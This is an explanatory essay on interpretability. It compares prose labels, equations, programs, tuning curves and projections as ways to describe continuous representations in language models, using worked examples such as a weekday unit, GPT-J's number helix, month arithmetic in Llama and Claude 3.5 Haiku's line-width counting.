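# Equations, code and plots as explanation formats for continuous neural representations

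## Continuous representations and four ways to describe them

Interpretability research tries to work out what trained neural networks compute and how. In much of this work, a researcher finds a part of a network that behaves in a regular way and describes what it does, usually with a short English phrase such as "words in French". These phrases suit things that are either present or absent in a text, but work less well for quantities that vary by degree, such as a temperature, a date or a person's age. Networks often store such a quantity as a position along a curve, and researchers have begun to describe these curves with equations, computer programs and plots.

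### Activations, features and manifolds

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for the token, usually several thousand. An activation is one of these numbers or the whole list. A list of 4,000 numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. Activation space is the space that contains every possible list at one layer.

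The simplest unit to study is a single neuron, which produces one number per token. But many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, so researchers often study directions in activation space instead. A feature is such a direction, and its strength on a given input is a single number.

The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation list x as a sum of a few directions out of a large set:

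x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …

Here the D's are the features and the z's are their strengths. Training makes the sum as close to x as possible while a penalty, or a hard limit, keeps nearly all the strengths at zero. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used one autoencoder with 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that single neurons can describe a language model as sparsely as SAE features do. The word "unit" can mean either a neuron or a feature.

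A feature fits a concept that has one direction and varies only in how strongly it is present. Quantities tend to be represented differently. If the activations of a group of units change smoothly with a quantity, they define a point at each value of the quantity, and the point moves along a curve as the value changes. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021), a review for neuroscientists, gives the smallest example, in which two neurons whose responses to an angle are sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart trace out a circle. With two quantities, the point moves over a surface. Such a curve or surface is a manifold.

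Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write a manifold as m(θ) = γ(θ)V + b. Here θ is the quantity being represented, γ gives the shape in a handful of dimensions, V places that shape in activation space and b shifts it. They concede that the word "manifold" is "partly hope". Researchers observe only activations that appear to lie on something curved and low-dimensional. The paper reports such shapes for age, temperature and colour in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Other groups have reported a ring for the days of the week, and Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describe a twisting curve that one model uses to count the characters in a line.

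An SAE can rebuild a curve only from straight directions. It could use a small fixed group of features as coordinates for the whole curve, or many features that are each active over one short stretch. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B fell in between, with many partly redundant features of different widths.

Describing features one at a time can hide the continuous structure they represent together. In *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature manifold and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither would lead a reader to suspect a scale. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a worse case, a manifold that arranges words by how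 well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". Twenty-three SAE features reconstruct it. Their labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and the boundaries between XML tags, but none mentions rhyme. A reader with the full list might notice how often the letters "or" appear, which a single label could not show.

### How a label comes about

Labels like these come from an explainer, a language model that researchers prompt to describe part of another network. In 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 as the explainer for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Paulo and colleagues later built an open version for SAE features. They run ten million tokens through the model and record where each feature is active. For each feature they pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens, mark the active tokens, include the activation strengths,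 and prompt the explainer for a short description of what the snippets have in common. At their prices, describing a million features costs about $200.

The label depends a good deal on which snippets the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest examples tends to write a specific description that fits them but fails on weaker ones. When the examples are spread evenly over all levels of activation, the description can become too broad to be useful. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from an image model. One feature's images show green, court-like surfaces with line markings at low activation and a tennis ball at high activation, so anyone who looked only at the top images would call it a ball feature.

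The prompt can further limit what an explanation captures. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the explainer receives ten examples with the highest activations, fifteen with an activation of zero, and an instruction to describe the main pattern "in as concise a way as possible". It receives no examples with intermediate activations, so it could hardly report a gradual rise and fall even if it were capable of detecting one.

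Researchers usually score a label by giving it to a second language model. In OpenAI's method, that model predicts the activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. Paulo and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no test of whether the scorer can identify, from the label, which snippets activate the feature. They argue that a feature is inactive on almost all text, so predicting "off" or "on at the average level" should account for most of the variation. This is a good argument for features that switch on and off, but whether it holds for a feature that covers part of a curve depends on how much of the interesting variation occurs while the feature is on.

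Prose descriptions can also be long. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn an activation list into a few paragraphs of text, and another copy to rebuild the list from the text alone. The rebuilt lists account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The texts sometimes contain invented details, and each one requires generating hundreds of tokens, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Unlike a label, each text describes one activation on one input, not what a unit does across inputs.

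### One invented unit, described several ways

Suppose a unit responds only to the names of weekdays. Number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, call the number d, and let the activation be

a(d) = max(0, cos(2π(d − 2)/7))

The cosine peaks at d = 2 (Wednesday) and repeats every seven days. The "max" replaces negative values with zero, so the unit's activation is 1 on Wednesday, about 0.62 on Tuesday and Thursday, and 0 on the other four days. An explainer given only the strongest examples would see sentences about Wednesday and would presumably answer "Wednesday".

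To put a number on what that label loses, one can use R², the share of variation that a description accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²

Here a is the real activation on each day, â is the predicted activation and ā is the average over the week. A perfect description scores 1. Predicting the average every time scores 0, and anything less accurate scores below 0. For the weekday unit, the average is 0.32 and the denominator is 1.056. If we read the label as "1 on Wednesday, 0 otherwise", it is wrong by 0.62 on two days, so the numerator is 0.777 and R² is about 0.26.

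| Description | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Other days | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unit itself | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | |
| "Wednesday" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| "Tuesday to Thursday", read as 1 or 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| "Tuesday to Thursday", read as 0.75 or 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.91 |
| "Wednesday, and about half as strongly the days beside it" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.97 |
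| The formula | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 1 |

The bare label loses about three quarters of the variation, but ten words of better English recover nearly all of it. So a claim that formulas beat prose means little unless we know which prose the formulas were compared with. The row with 0.75, the unit's average activation on the days when it is active, follows the on-or-off reasoning of Paulo and colleagues. It also does well, but it omits that activation is higher on Wednesday than on the neighbouring days.

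The score also depends on choices unrelated to the description. The figures above count only weekday names. Over ordinary text, which consists almost entirely of other words that don't activate the unit, the score for the label "Wednesday" rises to about 0.56 if the seven days are equally frequent. Using correlation on the seven days alone, the label scores 0.71.

A formula, the first of the four alternatives to a label, takes the value of the quantity and returns an activation, or a point on a manifold. Its user must first know what the quantity is and extract it from the input. That is easy for weekdays, and Gurnee and colleagues found it feasible for character counts, but they warn that the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that are hard to put on a scale. Neuroscience has the same limitation, as Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) note in *Letting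 the neural code speak*: standard formulas describe cells in the primary visual cortex, but there is no comparable mathematics for higher areas.

A program is code that anyone can run on new inputs. The weekday unit needs three lines of Python:

```
from math import cos, pi
def unit(d):
    return max(0, cos(2 * pi * (d - 2) / 7))
```

So far this only restates the formula, but a program can also take raw text, look for the name of a day, handle abbreviations and make exceptions. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses programs in this fuller sense. Each takes a sentence and predicts how one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, will distribute its weight over the words.

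A tuning curve is a plot of one unit's average activation against the value of a quantity. For the weekday unit it looks like this:

```
Mon |                       0
Tue | ############          0.62
Wed | ####################  1
Thu | ############          0.62
Fri |                       0
Sat |                       0
Sun |                       0
```

The reader picks a day and reads off the height of its bar. This requires no equation, but someone still has to choose the horizontal axis. Because the heights are averages, a unit with an activation of 2 on half of all Wednesdays and 0 on the rest would produce the same Wednesday bar as a unit with an activation of 1 every Wednesday.

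The format comes from neuroscience, where *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) describes an old disagreement about how to read it. Neighbouring values are easiest to tell apart where the curve is steep, rather than at its flat peak, but people commonly name a neuron after its peak, much as an explainer does. One of the paper's examples is a set of four cricket neurons that sense wind direction, each with a cut-off cosine curve much like the weekday unit's. With little noise, such a neuron was most informative about winds 67° away from its peak. With three times the noise, it was most informative at the peak. Similarly, the weekday unit separates Monday from Tuesday best, which a person who knew it as the "Wednesday" unit would not guess. Its activation changes by 0.62 between Monday and Tuesday and by only 0.38 between Tuesday and Wednesday.

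A projection is a flat or three-dimensional picture of many activations at once, so it needs more than one unit. If each day of the week has a unit with the same profile, centred on that day, then each day has a list of seven activations. Wednesday's is 0, 0.62, 1, 0.62, 0, 0, 0. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these lists vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. A plot of the first two directions shows the seven days evenly spaced around a circle, in calendar order. It captures 85% of the variation and leaves out the other 15%, which lies in four further directions.

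A researcher can make a projection from the activations alone, before having any idea what the quantity is, and colour the points afterwards. A reader can use it to predict which inputs the network represents as similar, but not how active any particular unit will be. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that a full set of tuning curves determines the geometry, but many different sets can produce the same geometry. For example, two units with plain cosine and sine responses would put the seven days on the same circle as the seven units do.

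### What "fit" can mean

Two standards apply to all of these formats. Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the network's activations or behaviour, including on inputs not used to make it. Readability is how well a person can use the explanation to predict what the network will do. An explanation can do well on one standard and badly on the other. A program made up of a million stored cases might be exact but useless to a reader, while the label "Wednesday" is easy to apply but can lead to wrong predictions about Tuesday.

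Papers often use the word "fit" for several kinds of fidelity. The easiest to establish is fit to the data used to build the explanation, and sometimes it is automatic. For example, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a concept with a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that join at chosen points. The spline passes exactly through the average activation for each of the concept's values, so R² at those points would be 1 even if the averages were random.

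Fitting new inputs is harder. Hayes and colleagues choose among candidate programs by their performance on text that the language model that wrote them has not seen. This guards only against failure on more text of the same sort. OpenAI cautioned that its high-scoring explanations described correlations and could perform very badly on texts unlike those in the sample. If all the data on the weekday unit came from sentences about appointments, we would not know how the unit responds to a character named Wednesday.

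Descriptions that agree on the observed points can differ between them. At d = 2.5, halfway from Wednesday to Thursday, the cosine formula gives 0.90, a straight line between the two days gives 0.81, and a table with seven entries gives no value. All three have an R² of 1 on the seven days, and no further data about whole days could distinguish them. A value of 2.5 could mean Wednesday night, uncertainty about which day it is, or nothing. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) calls the belief that such points stand for intermediate values the "continuous manifold assumption", and its tests on the weekday ring provide evidence against it.

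An explanation can pass all these checks and still be wrong about what the activation does. If the rest of the network did not use the weekday unit, the formula would still match the unit perfectly, but changing the unit would not affect the output. To test for this, a researcher has to intervene on the activation. Activation patching replaces an activation inside the running model with another value, such as swapping the one from a sentence about Monday for the one from a sentence about Wednesday, and records how the output changes. Steering moves an activation along a chosen direction or curve for the same purpose. Goodfire tried both kinds of path in a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Moving the activation along the fitted curve made the predicted car roll smoothly over the hills, while moving it in a straight line between two positions garbled the frames and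 sometimes made the car jump to another place.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) evaluates prose labels with an observational test and an intervention test. The first checks whether a neuron is active on all the texts that match the label and on no others. The second checks whether the neuron carries the named concept through to the model's output. A label can pass either test and fail the other. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description covers the inputs that activate it.

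Programs allow an especially direct intervention because they can replace the part of the model they describe. Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the attention heads in three language models with programs, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average. For some heads, this is strong evidence that the programs are accurate. But in one of the models, TinyLlama, switching the same heads off altogether did no more damage than replacing them with programs until roughly a quarter of the heads were gone.

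## Formulas fitted to numbers, stars and beliefs in language models

The formula for the weekday unit was already known, but in a trained model a researcher has only the activations and must guess what kind of equation might produce them, fit its coefficients and test the result. The most detailed attempt so far concerns the whole numbers from 0 to 99.

### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, whose neurons are the simplest to interpret.

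Two patterns in GPT-J's activations suggested a form for the equation. The first principal component rises in nearly a straight line from 0 to 99. And a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence down into regular waves, has strong peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, meaning that parts of the activation repeat every two, five or ten numbers. This makes sense for decimal numbers, since the last digit repeats every ten and evenness every two. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because that wave was also strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. Their equation for the activation h on the number a is

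h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on a. C is a fitted matrix whose nine columns are directions in activation space, and the activation is the sum of these directions weighted by the nine values. Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, which the linear term stretches into a helix, like a coiled spring. Here four circles share one linear term, and the paper calls the combined shape a generalized helix.

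The angle of a number on each circle is 360° × a/T, where T is the period, minus any whole turns. For 17 this gives:

| Period | Angle of 17 | Cosine | Sine | Other numbers at the same angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | −1 | 0 | all odd numbers |
| 5 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 2, 7, 12, 22, … |
| 10 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 | 7, 27, 37, … |
| 100 | 61.2° | 0.48 | 0.88 | none below 100 |

So B(17) is [17, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, 0.48, 0.88]. The number 18 is only 3.6° further along the largest circle but on the opposite side of the smallest. The number 27 matches 17 on the three small circles and is 36° away on the largest. (The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so one of the nine columns does nothing.)

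To find C, Kantamneni and Tegmark took the activations on the token for a at each layer, reduced them to 100 dimensions with PCA, fitted the matrix by linear regression and mapped the result back to the full activation space. The reduction should lose almost nothing because there are only 100 distinct points to fit. These models process tokens from left to right, so the activation on a cannot depend on b.

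They then tested whether the model could work with the formula's output in place of the real activation. Suppose the model is processing 60 + 25. The researchers replace the activation on 60 with the formula's value for 17 and measure how much the score of the answer 42 rises. This score is a logit, the number that a model assigns to each possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. They averaged over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with the real activation for a, with its first nine principal components, and with a polynomial made up of nine powers of a. These are the results for GPT-J at the best layer:

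| Task | Real activation | Nine principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 (odd or even) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real activation, and PCA has roughly three quarters. By construction, the first nine principal components account for at least as much of the variation in the activations as any other nine-dimensional approximation. The helix therefore has an R² no higher than PCA's, yet it preserves more of what the model uses to add, so a researcher who chose between the two by R² would have chosen the wrong one.

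The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation x − a = 0. The result on the equation is the most surprising, because the model only has to repeat a to solve it. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the activations probably contain structure that their formula omits.

The controls for addition are good. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA on the other 20%. A helix fitted after shuffling the order of the numbers had no useful effect, so the form is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix directions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

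The paper also shows how little a high R² can mean. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to the number activations, with an R² of 0.997, and tried to do addition by adding positions along the line. For answers below 100, fewer than 20% were correct, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a tiny error gives the wrong number. They conjecture that the circles protect against such errors, since 17 and 18 are far apart on some of them.

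### The Clock algorithm and its missing step

Numbers placed on a circle can be added by adding their angles. For 17 + 25 on the circle with period 100, 61.2° + 90° = 151.2°, which is the angle of 42. With period 10, the angles are 252° and 180°, which add up to a full turn plus 72°, the angle of every number that ends in 2. Earlier researchers had found this procedure, known as the Clock algorithm, in small networks trained on modular addition.

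Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in the same way. It represents a and b as helices on their own tokens. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token. The MLPs, blocks of neurons that process each token separately, then build the helix for a + b there in layers 14 to 18. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into an answer.

Each stage has decent evidence behind it. On the last token, a helix for a + b sometimes preserves more of the model's behaviour than 27 principal components. Of the 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84% of the heads' combined effect. The paper also fits the input to each of 4,587 selected neurons, about 1% of the total, with a sum of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b. With these fitted inputs in place and all other neurons held at their averages, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with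 the real inputs to the same neurons.

What the authors could not isolate is the addition itself. The model has to get from separate cosines and sines for a and b to the cosine of their sum, and the natural way is a trigonometric identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

They hypothesise that the MLPs use something like this, but they never found the products on the right-hand side. They have shown a helix for each input and a helix for the result, but the step between them is unknown. Other procedures can also produce the result from the inputs. For example, some one-layer networks add by a different method called the Pizza algorithm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for a + b fits less well, and the authors suspect that this model uses modified algorithms.

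The formula helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Its wrong numerical answers are exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. A number that is off by 10 has the right position on three of the four circles. The authors also checked whether failures to carry a digit could explain the errors, and found no sign that they did.

### Months and weekdays as ordinary sums

Language models also represent the months as a circle, with December next to January. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B computes the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating half a turn around the circle.

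The model's errors are evidence against rotation. On a circle, finding the month four months after November is no harder than finding the month four months after January. But Llama was right every time the sum was 12 or less, and only 55% of the time when the answer wrapped around into the next year.

Patching provides stronger evidence. The researchers located a small set of directions that carry the result at layer 18 and swapped their contents between prompts. When they moved the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month prompts, it gave one of the two expected numbers in more than 60% of cases and never gave a month. Month prompts with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though the answer to both is March. Moving the result of 6 + 8 into a month prompt made the model answer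 February, and patches of this kind worked about as often as the model gets months right without patching.

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP at layer 18. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that MLP left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same work, describes each group as solving a small problem, finding the remainder when the sum is divided by the group's period. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 for period 2 and 4 for periods 5 and 10. No group has the period of 12 or 7 that one would expect if the model added on the circle of months or weekdays.

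These neurons also come close to the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark were missing. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two inputs. On the months, weekdays and hours tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one input from the starting month, day or hour and the other from the number to be added, which would allow products like those in the identity. Feucht and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. On plain addition, however, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both inputs.

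The steering results are weaker than the patching results. The researchers used plain addition problems to find the directions of the circles, then moved the activations to the angles for a chosen sum while the model answered a question about months. On average the answers shifted to the intended month, but only after they had made the circles ten times larger than normal. Goodfire calls the resulting story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Patching doesn't need this enlargement because it moves real activations from one prompt to another. Steering also varied by prompt, working well on "seven months after January" but mostly failing on "three months after January".

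For weekdays, the patching results make sense only if Monday counts as 5, while steering works best with Saturday as 0, and the authors have no good explanation for either. They also did not study how the model turns 14 into February. At the last token, a circle for the answer shows up reliably only in layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. So although the circle of months is a fair description of how Llama represents a month, it is misleading about how the model adds to one.

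### Periodic patterns that a model may not use

The Fourier peaks that inspired the helix are even less informative on their own. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including older word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers, and models with very different architectures. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved.

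Fu and colleagues then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same ten billion tokens. The LSTM had the larger peak at period 10. But when they trained a linear classifier to read a number's last digit from its embedding, it did no better than chance on the LSTM and scored 85 on the transformer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. Each number sits on a line at position u + 4t, where u is its last digit and t is the number of tens. The average position of numbers ending in u rises by one each time u increases by one. The strength of the pattern with period 10 depends only on these averages, so there is a clear peak. But 17 sits at 7 + 4 = 11 and 23 sits at 3 + 8 = 11, so the position doesn't always determine the last digit.

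This result undermines any argument that infers what a model can do with numbers from a set of peaks alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark's main finding does not rely on that inference, because they used the peaks to choose their periods and then tested the fitted helix by patching.

### Deriving a circle from text statistics

The equations so far were guesses that turned out to fit, but Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive one in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They begin with word embeddings, which a simple model learns from how often words appear near each other. They assume that how often two months appear together, compared with chance, depends only on the time between them, so January and March would have the same relationship as June and August.

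The derivation has three steps:

1. Make a table with a row and a column for each month, in which every entry measures how much more often than chance the two months occur together.
2. Under the assumption, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table, which are the patterns that it only stretches or shrinks, are waves that fit a whole number of times into the year.
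3. By an earlier result on word embeddings, the principal components of the embeddings are the table's strongest eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its strength.

The coordinates of a month are therefore a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year, then a smaller pair that completes two, and so on:

w(x) ∝ [a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), …]

Here x runs from −1 to 1 over the year. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the gap between two words, as it roughly does in Wikipedia, the theory also gives the size of each pair. For a large number of evenly spaced words, it is

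aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. With σ = 1, the second pair is 52% as large as the first and the third is 35%. A flat plot of the first two components thus looks like a circle, and the smaller waves appear as ripples in further dimensions. For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, a similar derivation gives an open, rippled curve.

The predicted shapes closely match embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of language models. When Karkada and colleagues deleted the statistics on how often months appear with each other, the months (without the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry enough information to place the months, but words with no season, such as "one" to "seventeen", do not.

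The proof covers only word embeddings, and the match with language models is only empirical. The exact equations also require evenly spaced words, so the predicted shape for the US states had to be computed numerically.

This theory helps explain why a circle can exist in Llama without being used for rotation. If the calendar leaves a circular pattern in ordinary text, a model could pick it up just by learning which words occur together. Finding the circle would then be weak evidence that the model uses any particular algorithm.

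### A sphere for the night sky

Numbers and months vary along one dimension. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a two-dimensional surface in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They took 188 objects, made up of 85 bright stars, the 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences such as "the closest constellation to X is". Then they fitted a linear map from the leading principal components of the activations to the object's position on a sphere:

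(x, y, z) = (sin δ, cos δ · sin α, cos δ · cos α)

The angles α (right ascension) and δ (declination) are the sky's versions of longitude and latitude.

This fit predicts sky positions from activations, the reverse of the helix fit. Its R² is the share of variation in sky positions that the activations account for, so it doesn't measure how well a sphere accounts for the activations. In many of the models, though, the sphere lies mostly in the second to fourth principal components, so it does make up a large part of the activations' variation on these prompts.

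To test the map, the researchers left out each object in turn and predicted its position from the others. In six of the seven models, R² reached 65% to 85% at the best layers, and the median error fell to between 12° and 21°. A random guess would typically be off by 90°, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°. The predictions were much worse for the seventh model, gpt-oss-120b. Yet when asked for coordinates directly, it located more than 70% of the objects, excluding constellations, to within 1°. Other models that could reason before answering did about as well. These models can therefore give positions far more precisely than the sphere would suggest, and gpt-oss-120b can do so even though it shows little sign of the sphere.

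Berdnikov and Liokumovich did more than most to compare rival formulas. Two stars on the celestial equator at 1° and 359° of right ascension are 2° apart on a sphere, but a flat map would place them at opposite edges, 358° apart. Once the researchers set aside declination, which is nearly the same in both versions, the distances between activations did not support the flat map. They also found no consistent sign that a star's distance from Earth affects how far out its activation lies, as it would in a three-dimensional map.

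The sphere's role is much less clear. With more general sentences, such as "the temperature of X is", it almost vanished from the top eight components. The correct answer to every original prompt is a neighbour of the named object, so objects close together in the sky have similar correct answers, which might be enough to put them close together in activation space. The paper includes no intervention on the sphere and lists its role as an open question.

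### Two quantities at once

Formulas would be especially useful if researchers could fit one for each quantity and then combine them. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama 3.2 1B in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers from a normal distribution, a bell curve defined by its mean μ and standard deviation (spread) σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely followed that curve. The paper calls this internal estimate of the distribution a belief.

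The researchers averaged the activations for each of several means with the spread fixed at 100, and for each of several spreads with the mean fixed at 500. Both sets of averages lay along smooth curves, and they fitted a spline to each. They then tested whether the two curves were enough to predict every other combination:

c(μ, σ) ≈ c(500, 100) + u(μ) + v(σ)

For example, to predict the point for a mean of 300 and a spread of 50, one starts at the point for (500, 100) and adds the shift u from changing the mean to 300 and the shift v from changing the spread to 50. If this worked, a grid of ten means and ten spreads would require 19 measurements instead of 100.

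The predicted points did not match the measured ones, even though each spline described its own curve well. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the mean and the spread interact, so that the effect of changing one depends on the other. The mismatch rules out only one simple sum around one starting point, and a formula with an interaction term might still succeed. Kantamneni and Tegmark's equation for the last token has such a term, a helix for a + b, which it adds to the helices for a and b.

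For steering, the spline was good enough without an equation. Moving activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 produced predictions centred on 500 with far too large a spread, while moving them along the spline kept the spread much closer to 100. But the spline describes only the model's settled beliefs, not how they change. When a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to 700, the activations left the spline during the transition. The model's predictions moved quickly to the new mean but became much more spread out, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

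### What an equation adds to an accurate table

A researcher can always make a table of the average activation for each value, and it will fit its own data perfectly. In the 100-dimensional space that Kantamneni and Tegmark used, such a table has 10,000 entries for the numbers 0 to 99, while the matrix C in their helix formula has 900. Nine principal components also need 900 entries for their directions, plus another 900 for the numbers' positions along them. The helix replaces those positions with a one-line formula. Karkada and colleagues go further by using a single value, σ, to set the relative sizes of all the waves. But their formula gives only the shape, so a researcher still has to find where it lies in activation space.

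A fitted equation counts as compression only if it is short. Any table of 100 values can be written exactly as a sum of up to 100 waves, so the fact that an activation "can be written as" Fourier features is not informative. The informative findings are that just nine terms account for so much of the activation, and that they no longer fit when the numbers are shuffled.

Equations and splines can also both predict values that nobody measured, and which does better depends on the quantity. A smooth curve through the points for 16 and 18 would put 17 between them and miss the alternation between odd and even. In the patching tests on addition, the polynomial, which is a smooth curve of this sort, had less than half the effect of the helix. For a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the mean in the belief study, a spline may do as well as an equation.

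An equation always gives an answer beyond the measured range, but that answer can be misleading. The helix puts 117 at the same place as 17 on all four circles, and only the linear term separates them. But GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently, and Kantamneni and Tegmark restricted their fit to numbers below 100.

The terms of an equation may also have meanings of their own, whereas the coefficients of a spline rarely do. The value of σ describes how quickly words about different times stop appearing together, and anyone can check it against a body of text. Similarly, the parameters in the standard equation for cells in the primary visual cortex correspond to properties such as a preferred orientation. The helix's period of 10 gave reason to expect that errors of exactly 10 would be common, and they are. The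 period of 12 for the months made it just as natural to expect that Llama adds by rotating, but it does something else.

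## Tuning curves and projections, and the shapes that projection can create

Researchers can plot a curve before anyone has an equation for it. In a study first published in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues relied mostly on plots to explain how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line of text.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. To predict the next line break, a model has to count the characters since the last one, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. A person can see how long the lines are on the page, but the model receives only tokens, which carry no character counts. In the paper's main example, the earlier lines suggest a limit of 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word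 needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, but only eight remain, so it belongs on a new line.

The researchers removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku reliably predicted the breaks. To find out how, they searched ten million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers of a model at once. Dozens of features were related to line breaks, but reading the snippets that activate each one, which is the usual basis for a prose label, did not make clear how the features differed.

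The researchers plotted each feature's average activation against the number of characters since the last line break and found ten features with smooth, hill-shaped tuning curves. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. The hills get wider at higher counts, and for most counts two features are active. The researchers did not know at first that character count was the right horizontal axis. Before they looked at features, they had tested for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width.

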